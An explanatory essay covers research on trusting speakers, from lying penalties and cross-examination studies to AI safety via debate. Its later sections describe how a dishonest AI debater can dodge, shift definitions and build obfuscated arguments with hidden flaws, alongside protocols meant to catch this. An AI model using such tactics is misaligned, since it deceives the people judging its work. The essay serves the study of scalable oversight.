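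The exchange makes sense only for speakers who will need the same audience again. A health agency will, but someone selling a miracle cure from a market stall may not. Willingness to admit drawbacks could therefore be a sign of honesty, but these experiments didn't compare honest promoters with dishonest ones. A dishonest promoter might win the same trust by admitting something trivial, like a car seller who mentions a scratch on the door but not the faulty gearbox. A rule that makes sellers disclose specified faults is harder to exploit, because they can't choose which faults to admit.

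Stating uncertainty also seems to reduce trust immediately. Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in different parts of its answer. One version marked only low-confidence passages, in orange, and another also marked high-confidence passages, in green. Both versions made people less willing to trust and share the answers. Because the second version still included orange passages, the result isn't evidence that people dislike a fully confident AI. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, certain-sounding words seemed to help Claude persuade people.

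If experts lose credibility by expressing doubt and face no penalty for sounding certain, an expert who describes the evidence accurately will be less persuasive than a bluffer. The bluffer's advantage may not last, though, if listeners later find out who was wrong.

### Confidence after a mistake

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and two colleagues asked participants to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one less so. According to The Psychologist, participants found the confident witness more credible at first. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible.

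Both witnesses were wrong, so accuracy alone can't explain the reversal. The cautious witness was unsure about the detail she got wrong, so her mistake gives little reason to doubt what she is sure of. The confident witness was sure of something false, so listeners can no longer treat his certainty as a sign that he is right.

Psychologists call a speaker well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the things they are 80% sure of are true. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they have nothing better to go on, and stop relying on it once they see how well calibrated the speaker is. Sensitivity to calibration seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, while children aged five and six considered confidence and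 accuracy separately but did not discredit informants for bad calibration.

A written record can apply the same penalty automatically. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they claim to be certain, their expected score is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. They get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

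Even a short record can be strong evidence. Suppose a good adviser is right 80% of the time on two-option questions and a charlatan is right half the time. The good adviser is (0.8/0.5)⁴, or about 6.6, times as likely to give four correct answers in a row, so seeing four raises a listener's belief that the adviser is good from 50% to 87%. But listeners have to find out which answers were correct. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an AI adviser's record only when they got this feedback.

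A dishonest adviser can also build a good record by telling the truth about small things until a large lie becomes worthwhile. Another trick is to show people only part of the record. Someone could tell half of 1,024 people that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this with only the half who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one person will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row from someone with no forecasting skill. A record is much harder to manipulate if someone other than the speaker keeps it and counts every claim.

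### Making lies cost more than they earn

A bad record deters only people who need a good one. A fine can deter others, if it is large enough and likely enough. Suppose a seller can gain $1,000 by lying about a car, and the fine for lying is $5,000. If the authorities catch 10% of liars, the expected fine is $500 and lying pays. If they catch 25%, the expected fine is $1,250 and it doesn't. In general, a fine deters a lie when

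chance of being caught × fine > gain from lying

If a seller gains $1,000 from a lie and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. A fine that large may not help if the seller has only $3,000 to lose. The authorities would then have to catch more than a third of liars.

Fining honest sellers by mistake weakens the deterrent against lying. Suppose a court fines 25% of liars and 10% of honest sellers $5,000 each. A liar expects to lose $1,250 and an honest seller $500. Lying adds only $750 in expected fines, so the $1,000 gain makes it worthwhile again. Some honest sellers may also say nothing rather than risk a fine.

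When penalties work, they make an assertion evidence that the claim is true. Suppose speakers confidently assert 90% of true claims, and the threat of a fine cuts the share of false claims they assert from 90% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of an assertion then rises from 1 to 3, so a listener who thought a claim 50% likely to be true should raise that to 75% on hearing it asserted. The listener can do this without checking the claim, as long as they know the speaker risks a penalty.

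Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied such risks in a 1998 book about how voters can make good choices when they know little about the issues. Lupia (2004) presents their model in *The Democratic Dilemma*. A listener has to choose between two options, and a speaker tells her that one is "better" or "worse" than the other. She isn't sure whether he knows the answer or wants the same outcome. If nothing else constrains the speaker, he can persuade her only if she thinks he may know something and is more likely than not to share her interests. This is why it matters whether speakers disclose who pays them.

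Lupia and McCubbins then added outside forces that can make up for a lack of shared interests. These include a penalty for making false statements and verification, which they modelled as a chance that the truth replaces whatever the speaker said. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be better, the speaker knows which one is, and there is a 30% chance that he shares the listener's interests. If he lies whenever he doesn't, his advice is right 30% of the time. With a 50% chance of verification, the advice that reaches her is right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the time, so she can reasonably follow it even though the speaker probably wants her to choose badly.

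The last force is the effort or money a speaker must spend to be heard at all. A lobbyist who spends $10,000 to address a committee shows that the decision matters to him, but not that his advice is good for the committee. Such spending favours truth only if honest speakers have more to gain from being heard than dishonest ones. A company that advertises a good product may have more to gain, since it can expect satisfied customers to come back.

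The experimenters tested the model by having participants predict coin tosses for a dollar per correct prediction. An adviser, who told them "heads" or "tails", earned money in some trials when the participant succeeded and in others when the participant failed. Hidden rolls of a die could determine the adviser's interests and whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed. Selected trials added verification, costly effort or a penalty for lying. The model predicted that advice would both persuade people and help them choose well only if the penalty or the chance of verification was high enough. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge in a range of such settings. A coin toss suits this test because participants have no argument to assess and can judge the advice only by the adviser's incentives. Outside the laboratory, listeners seldom know those incentives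 so precisely.

People often have to guess whose side a speaker is on. In a survey experiment with 1,464 people, researchers told most participants that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. The researchers expected the host to have less influence on people who thought he knew little about the subject or who seldom agreed with him. Lupia treats these perceptions of the speaker as more basic than shared ideology. They can be wrong, so a speaker who only seems to share a listener's interests can mislead her. Penalties and verification are useful partly because they work even when she has misjudged the speaker.

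Penalties for lying and threats of verification also seem to help when experts disagree. In Boudreau and McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth?*, participants acting as jurors made somewhat better decisions after hearing competing experts, and improved more when the experts also faced penalties for lying or a threat of verification. In their related study, *Competition in the Courtroom*, competing testimony alone didn't bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones, or make decisions on hard problems as good as those on easy ones. Adding penalties or a threat of verification improved decisions dramatically, which suggests that jurors who can't tell which expert is right can still choose well if both experts are deterred from lying.

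## Cross-examination by an opponent

A threat to verify what someone says deters lies only if somebody can carry it out. In court, the opposing lawyer does most of this checking by questioning witnesses after they testify. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Wigmore knew that lawyers abused it and even suggested that in some ways it filled the place that torture had held in medieval courts, but he still thought it valuable. In Watkins v. Sowders (1981), the US Supreme Court cited Wigmore's praise when it held that cross-examination was enough to show whether an eyewitness's identification was reliable.

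Cross-examination is thought to favor the truth because an honest witness can answer an unexpected question from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer that fits everything they have already said and any facts the questioner may know. Each further question gives the liar another chance to slip. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reports that many lawyers also believe cross-examination poses no problem for a truthful witness. The method depends on that belief being correct, because a slip is weak evidence of lying if the questions also trip up honest people.

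### What surviving ten questions proves

Suppose a lawyer asks ten hard questions, and a liar answers each one without a contradiction or retraction 90% of the time, while an honest witness does so 99% of the time (these figures are invented). The liar then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through all ten without a slip, and the honest witness has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). Because the honest witness is 2.6 times as likely to get through, a juror who starts out 50% confident that the witness is honest should move to 72% if there is no slip. A slip is stronger evidence and should lower the juror's confidence to 13%.

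Suppose that pressure and confusion lower the honest witness's chance to 95% per question. Then only 60% of honest witnesses survive, the ratio falls to 1.7, and surviving raises belief only to 63%. A slip's effect on belief changes even more, because 40% of honest witnesses now make one. It should lower belief only to 38%, and a juror who treats it as proof of lying will wrongly disbelieve those witnesses.

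Asking more questions of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Only 4% of liars survive thirty questions, but only 21% of honest witnesses do. A liar who has rehearsed enough to survive each question 95% of the time does exactly as well as an honest witness. The value of the questioning therefore depends heavily on how often honest witnesses fail a question. Experimenters can measure this because they know what the witness saw.

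### Children who gave up correct answers

In an experiment published in 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station and later gave half of them misleading information about it. Six weeks after the visit, an interviewer let each child describe it freely and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, using questions that came partly from court transcripts. The interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that they must have been heavy, then that it hadn't really happened and someone had told the child to say so.

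Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and their final answers were no more accurate than guesses, even among children whose first answers had all been right. In a repeat of the experiment, nine- and ten-year-olds changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but they still gave up 43% of their right answers.

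The children mostly still remembered the visit. In a later experiment, children did just as badly when the cross-examination came one to three days after the first interview instead of eight months. A week after the cross-examination, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They seem to have gone along with the interviewer without believing what they said. Hearing the plain questions a second time also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much.

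In transcripts of real trials, Zajac's team similarly found that 75% of children aged five to thirteen who testified about sexual abuse changed at least one part of their evidence under cross-examination. Some withdrew the allegation. The transcripts can't show which changes were corrections.

Wigmore's claim is mainly about liars, though, and most of these experiments had none. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment that included them. Adults coached some children to deny a wrongdoing they had seen and others to allege one they hadn't seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and wasn't coached. Most of the coached children lied at first. Cross-examination got the truth from them more often than repeating the plain questions did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations, and made them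 less accurate about neutral events.

Experienced trial lawyers had a little more success in a study of twelve children aged three to five, some of whom had come to believe false things after suggestive interviews. Many of these children gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

### Adults under pressure

Cross-examination can make adults' testimony less accurate too. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed people a video of a mock crime, and half of them then heard false details in a discussion with another viewer. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, knowing which four changes to their testimony would help a fictitious client. The barrister got 73% of witnesses to change at least one of these points, but nobody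 changed all four. Accuracy fell by 26%. Witnesses changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and by the end those who had heard the false details were about as accurate as those who hadn't.

An online experiment by psychologists at the University of Warwick had more mixed results. After seeing a staged theft in pictures, 151 people answered 20 yes-or-no questions, and three to five days later they were questioned again in the style of a cross-examination. The second round favoured truth in one sense, since people changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But their accuracy fell, because about 77% of their first answers had been right. For every 100 answers, about 25 changed from right to wrong and only 12 from wrong to right.

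At those rates, the questioning would improve a witness's accuracy only if fewer than about 62% of their answers were right to begin with. Cross-examination is most useful against a witness who is already likely to be wrong, which may also explain why it helped with the coached children and harmed the others. Some of the loss at Warwick had a cause other than the style of questioning, because thirty people who heard only plain questions in both rounds also became less accurate, falling from 73% to 65%.

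### Which questions do the damage

Confusing grammar clearly makes answers less accurate. The Warwick team mixed several kinds of question, including some with one "not" and some with two, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?" In the first experiment, people answered both kinds less accurately than plain questions. They took about 8 seconds to answer a plain question, 10 with one negative and 14 with two. People who added a description in their own words, which witnesses in court rarely get to do, were more accurate. Some of the others had therefore probably remembered the lockers correctly but said "yes" when they meant "no", or the reverse.

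Witnesses may also not realize that they have misunderstood a question. In an earlier experiment with children and adolescents, more than 90% could tell whether they had understood a simply worded question, but among those who thought they had understood a question in "lawyerese", only 54% were right.

The evidence on leading questions is less consistent. They did no harm at Warwick, even when they pushed people towards a wrong answer. In a second experiment with 352 people, when participants who had resisted a false suggestion then read that most other people agreed with it, they gave in only 5% of the time. But in the trial transcripts, many of the children's changes came straight after a leading question that challenged their honesty or memory. The Warwick participants were answering on a computer rather than facing a lawyer, and had committed to an answer only days earlier. A suggestion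 probably does more damage when it comes from someone in authority who clearly expects agreement.

Five- and six-year-olds whose teachers rated them low in self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness did particularly badly under cross-examination. In preliminary results, normal differences in intelligence, memory and language ability made little difference. For these children, cross-examination seems to have tested self-assurance more than memory. Zajac and colleagues point out that abused children also tend to score low on the same traits, so the witnesses whose evidence matters most may be the most likely to change their answers under cross-examination.

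Lawyers ask such questions deliberately. Legal textbooks advise them to control the witness, jump between topics, and avoid open questions, which let a witness volunteer damaging facts. According to *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, studies of transcripts from five countries show that lawyers rely heavily on closed, leading, repeated and complex questions when they cross-examine children. An opponent's job is to win, and making a witness look unreliable helps equally whether the witness is honest or lying.

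Jurors can correct for some of this if they notice how a lawyer got an answer. In one mock trial, a child's retraction reduced convictions only when the lawyer's questions had suited the child's age. Turtle and Wells (1988) found that mock jurors worked out what had happened better from videos of cross-examination than from videos of ordinary questioning, even though witnesses were less accurate under cross-examination. But in a McGill University study, adults who watched children being questioned correctly judged whether the children were lying 49% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52% after cross-examination, both close to chance.

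### Preparing the witness

Practising for cross-examination protects children at least partly, but warning them that it will be difficult doesn't seem to. Zajac's group developed a session of about 20 minutes in which children aged five to ten answered cross-examination questions about an unrelated topic and received feedback. The session encouraged them to be accurate, not just to stick to their answers. Children who had practised later changed fewer of their right answers than other children did, but changed their wrong answers just as often. Preparation should have this effect if it is to favour truth. The benefit faded with time, and even prepared children lost some accuracy.

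Liars can practise too. In the earlier example, preparation that takes an honest witness from 95% to 99% per question raises the likelihood ratio from 1.7 back to 2.6. If practice also takes the liar from 90% to 95%, the ratio is 1.5, lower than before either prepared. Rehearsing an account also makes people more confident in it, whether or not it is right.

### Consistent with what?

Liars can prepare more simply, by settling on one story and repeating it. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason inconsistencies between interviews don't normally indicate deception. They can do so if the interviewer makes the story hard to repeat.

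*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and distinguishes several things that a statement can be consistent with. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

| What the researchers compared | How much less consistent liars were (standard deviations) | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
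|---|---|---|
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

So liars are bad at matching facts they don't know the questioner has, but good at keeping their own stories consistent. The small difference in consistency within a single statement came mainly from rare outright contradictions, and the group result could be due to chance. (Questioning separate copies of the same witness might work better, and this is possible with AI debaters.) Only the comparison with outside evidence helps a juror much, and an ordinary cross-examiner may have none.

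### Asking first and showing the evidence later

Interviewers who do have evidence can use it in a way that gives a liar a chance to contradict it. The method, called the *strategic use of evidence*, relies on guilty and innocent suspects having different aims. A guilty suspect avoids mentioning incriminating facts and denies them if asked, while an innocent one has less reason to hide anything and mostly says what happened.

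Suppose a camera has recorded a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at the central station. If the interviewer mentions the recording at the start, a guilty suspect can make up a story that fits it, perhaps that a friend had asked for a favour. With the strategic method, the interviewer first asks for an account of the evening without mentioning the recording, then asks open questions about where the suspect went, and only then brings up the station. *Verbal Lie Detection* recommends revealing the evidence in steps, from a vague remark that the suspect had recently visited the station to the exact time and place on the recording. By then a guilty suspect may already have denied being there.

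Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues tested the strategic method in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Some had learned the method, and the others interviewed as they saw fit. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. Trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4% of cases, and untrained ones in 56.1%. If each group had 41 trainees, which fits both percentages, this is 35 correct judgements against 23. With groups this small, the true benefit of training could be anything from about 10 to 48 percentage points.

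The design does avoid one common problem, because Hartwig's trainees each had only one suspect to judge. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* warns that people who judge many statements in an experiment can learn what is normal for that set, which makes a method look better than it would be for a police officer with a single suspect. The review's best current advice to practitioners is to let the suspect give a free account first, then bring in independent information late and gradually.

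### How far to trust the large effect

A difference of 1.38 standard deviations is very large for research on lying, and some of it may come from selective publication. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) also found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones, and that they do so more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually instead of early. But it found signs that small studies had produced unusually large effects, so the size of some effects calls for considerable caution, though their direction seems more secure. In a later experiment, *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024), late disclosure again produced more contradictions, without damaging rapport between interviewer and suspect.

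Suspects can also adapt. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, guilty suspects contradicted the evidence less in the last phase of the interview than in the previous phase, probably because they realised how much the interviewer knew. Someone who expects hidden evidence from the start might say very little, or admit whatever a camera could have seen. This would make contradictions rarer, but an admission can be useful in itself. Asking questions before disclosing the evidence brought out more new information in that experiment, but late disclosure had no such effect in the 2024 one.

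A worse problem arises when the evidence is wrong. Say liars contradict the evidence 60% of the time and honest suspects 10% of the time, because they have forgotten something. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises belief in guilt from 50% to 86%. If one piece of evidence in ten is mistaken, and honest suspects always contradict a mistaken one, they now contradict the evidence 19% of the time. The ratio falls to 3.2, and belief should rise only to 76%. Interviewers often can't tell when their evidence is mistaken. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* notes that eyewitnesses make mistakes, yet researchers had apparently never studied what happens when interviewers unknowingly present false information.

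Holding back evidence also creates a legal problem, because a defence lawyer can't give good advice without knowing what the police have. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* contrasts psychologists' and lawyers' arguments about when the police should disclose evidence.

### Knowledge or composure

A witness mainly needs steady nerves and a settled story to get through a confusing and hostile cross-examination, and a practised liar can have both. Leading questions from someone in authority, tangled grammar and attacks on the witness's honesty can undermine a lie, but they also undermine true accounts. Repeating questions adds a little to the damage, and it doesn't catch a liar who gives the same answer again.

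To match facts that the questioner has kept back, a witness has to know what happened or guess what the questioner knows. Plain questions and the freedom to answer at length help an honest witness do this, and they give a liar more chances to say something false. The questioner then exposes the difference by revealing independent evidence, but only after the witness has committed to an account. If two questions checked this way each catch half of liars and 1% of honest witnesses, surviving both has a likelihood ratio of 3.9 in favor of honesty, compared with 1.7 for the ten hostile questions. An opponent who holds no facts can't ask such questions, which fits Block and Parker's finding that adversarial procedure uncovered more than a neutral judge did only when the less informed side had at least a hint.

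## Why debate between AI systems should favour truth, and where the proof stops

An AI system can debate a copy of itself, so that its opponent has the same knowledge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted to supervise AI on tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is good, even after seeing it.

In this version of debate, two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one wins, the other loses. The hope is that over many games the model learns to give honest answers because dishonest ones lose. Users could then take its first answer without running the debate. Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer.

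Debate's advantage for truth depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this claim as something to test in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen wrongly. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering every point about beaches and weather. Similarly, a novice who watches one game of Go between two strong players can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably stronger, without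 understanding the moves.

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then saw the whole picture and took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won for 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the classifier alone got 48.2% and the honest debater won 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name a digit before revealing any pixels. When it could change its digit during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar has more freedom in a debate in words than in this experiment, where the debaters could choose pixels but not fake them. The experiment was therefore close to the economists'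 case of two rivals disclosing verifiable evidence.

### Finding one false entry among 1,024

Debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to work through. Suppose a charity's accounts list 1,024 payments that add up to $512,000, but Alice claims they add up to $522,000. The judge has no time to check them all. The rules require Alice to give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512. The judge will notice if these don't add up to $522,000, and if they do, at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, has added up the payments himself and points to a half with a false total.

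Alice now has to split that half in the same way, into two groups of 256, and Bob again points to a false one. Each split halves the disputed group, so after ten splits in total Alice is defending a false figure for a single payment, and the judge looks at the receipt. Bob would still have had a false half to choose every time if Alice had spread the lie by adding about $10 to every payment. If her total had been correct, she could have given correct figures throughout, and any challenge by Bob would have ended at a correct entry.

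The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt. A list of a million payments would take only twenty splits. Without Bob, a judge who checked one random payment would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a single false entry. The improvement comes entirely from Bob knowing which half to challenge.

### What the theorem covers

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to work out how far such methods could go. It counts a computation as feasible if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge limited to polynomial time can solve some problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. An opponent who can reply extends the range again, and each further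 round of reply may extend it more. With *q* as the question and *H* as the judge's procedure, Alice can win if

there is a statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂, there is a statement *x*₃ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes

If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, the theorem guarantees that for every problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially long. Examples include working out who wins a Go-like game with a limited number of turns, and counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ.

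The guarantee has several conditions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- The judge follows an exact procedure and makes no mistakes.
- Anything the debaters reveal from outside the debate, such as a receipt or a pixel, is genuine.
- The debaters really compete. If both could gain from the same lie, neither would expose it.

Irving and colleagues therefore called these results analogies, and listed ways real debates might fall short. A judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a sound rebuttal, particularly if the rebuttal rests on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might have to rule on one inference full of unfamiliar terms. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two models that have both become honest might forget how to catch lies, and one could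 then start lying again and win for a while. The theorem describes perfect play and doesn't show that training will get close to it.

### Questioning a separate copy

The accounts example also relies on everyone agreeing about what each figure means. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes trials of debate with people standing in for AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one, before judges who knew less physics. The goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. When the rules made them focus on one claim at a time, they exploited ambiguous wording instead.

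For example, Alice might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She splits the total into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second figure, she can say that she meant to include 5, which gives 5 and 7. If he says that this counts 5 twice, she can say that she meant to exclude it. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater used the same tactic when arguing about the displacement of an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The debater sometimes counted the air as part of the iceberg and sometimes didn't, depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

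With AI debaters, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the claim, and ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will challenge, so it can't choose the definition that suits Alice. If the copy says yes, Bob attacks the addition, and if it says no, he attacks the second figure. If several copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a language model can easily be questioned this way by removing the earlier messages of the debate before asking.

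Copies of Alice could share a settled story, just as human accomplices can agree on one before the police separate them. But this would help Bob, who only needs the story to stay the same while he finds the false part. Questioning copies is therefore more useful than looking for inconsistencies between human suspects, which were an unreliable sign of lying in the interview studies.

In theory, questioning copies extends the range of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The judge could never read such a proof, but Bob can ask a copy of Alice about any line of it, which in effect commits her to the whole proof before the argument starts. Barnes and colleagues found that the technique also seemed to help in practice, although human debaters could only imitate it, for instance by bringing in a teammate who had not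 seen the later part of the debate.

### Keeping the honest side's work feasible

Bob could expose the false total because he had added up 1,024 payments. No computer could add up 2¹⁰⁰ payments, but the 2018 theorem would still assume that he had. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an honest debater with ordinary computing power could lose to a liar.

The 2023 paper removes this assumption for a smaller set of problems. In *doubly-efficient debate*, both the judge and the honest debater need only a feasible amount of computation. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of *T* log *T*, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version that uses copies, Alice writes out all her working, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

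Some steps can depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which is told to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice might exclude one study and estimate that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. If human judgement is perfectly consistent, the number of questions people must answer is the same however long the review is.

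This approach also answers a worry from 2018 about processes that involve chance. If Alice reports a simulation of the weather, for example, she could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an absurdly unlikely result. In the new protocol, each random number is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one chosen by a copy of Alice and one by a copy of Bob, with any whole part dropped. If either copy chooses at random, the result is random, so neither debater can rig the random events.

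The number of human judgements can be fixed and still be large. When people's answers vary, the number needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the final answer can change when their judgements change slightly. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires millions of ratings of one disputed step. A practical version could probably use far fewer, since the paper's proof is meant to show how the number grows, not to minimise it.

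The more serious limit is that Alice has to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. An AI may reach an answer quickly through concepts that people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can follow may be too long for the AI ever to produce. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Splitting the question, as with the charity's accounts, avoids this because the debaters spell out only the part in dispute, but it requires Bob to know which part to dispute.

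### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The physics debates went wrong at this point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Researchers already knew this was possible in theory, but Barnes and Christiano found that it happened in ordinary language and that the arguments were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

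Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and that there are none above it. Bob knows that one of these is false. To say which, he would have to start factoring the number, and if he guesses, Alice can split the range again.

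Alice can do something similar with almost any false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. With a slightly more elaborate version of the trick, she can keep splitting the false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, like a single false payment in the charity's accounts. But this time nobody has added up the halves, so Bob doesn't know which half contains the false claim.

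When Bob fails to find a flaw, how much this should reassure the judge depends on his chance of finding one if it exists. If that chance is *f*, and he never wrongly objects to a sound argument, his failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *f*) in favour of the argument. If Bob finds 99% of flaws, the ratio is 100, which raises the judge's belief that the argument is sound from 50% to 99%. But if an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, checking one step at random finds the flaw only 0.1% of the time. The ratio is then 1.001, which raises belief from 50% to 50.03%. Even checking 100 different steps would raise it only to 53%. To reach a ratio of 20, Bob would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

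The judge can't reject a long argument just because an opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about every long and honest argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. In two that Barnes and Christiano show, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any of the most detailed claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

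An expert can sometimes sense that an argument is obfuscated. In the RSA example, Bob might explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his own proof, so nobody should expect him to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate could probably handle this case. But in physics, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of problems, and that is hard to pass on to a judge. The evidence is limited to a small group of debaters working on a few physics questions. According to a reply below the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

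Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have ordinary computing power, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to check in full or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required at least 100 bad steps out of 1,000, then 30 random checks would miss all of them about 4% of the time. The later work on obfuscated arguments mostly builds on this kind of robustness.

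### Making the speaker find the mistake

In the debates above, Bob loses if he can't locate Alice's error. *Prover-estimator debate* gives the harder task to Alice. Bob only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice, who wrote the argument, has to show where his probabilities are wrong. Similarly, Shin's arbitrator puts the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence.

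The protocol dates from 2025. A corrected version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, repairs an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of a stable argument. It works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
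2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice bet on, she earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
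5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probability.

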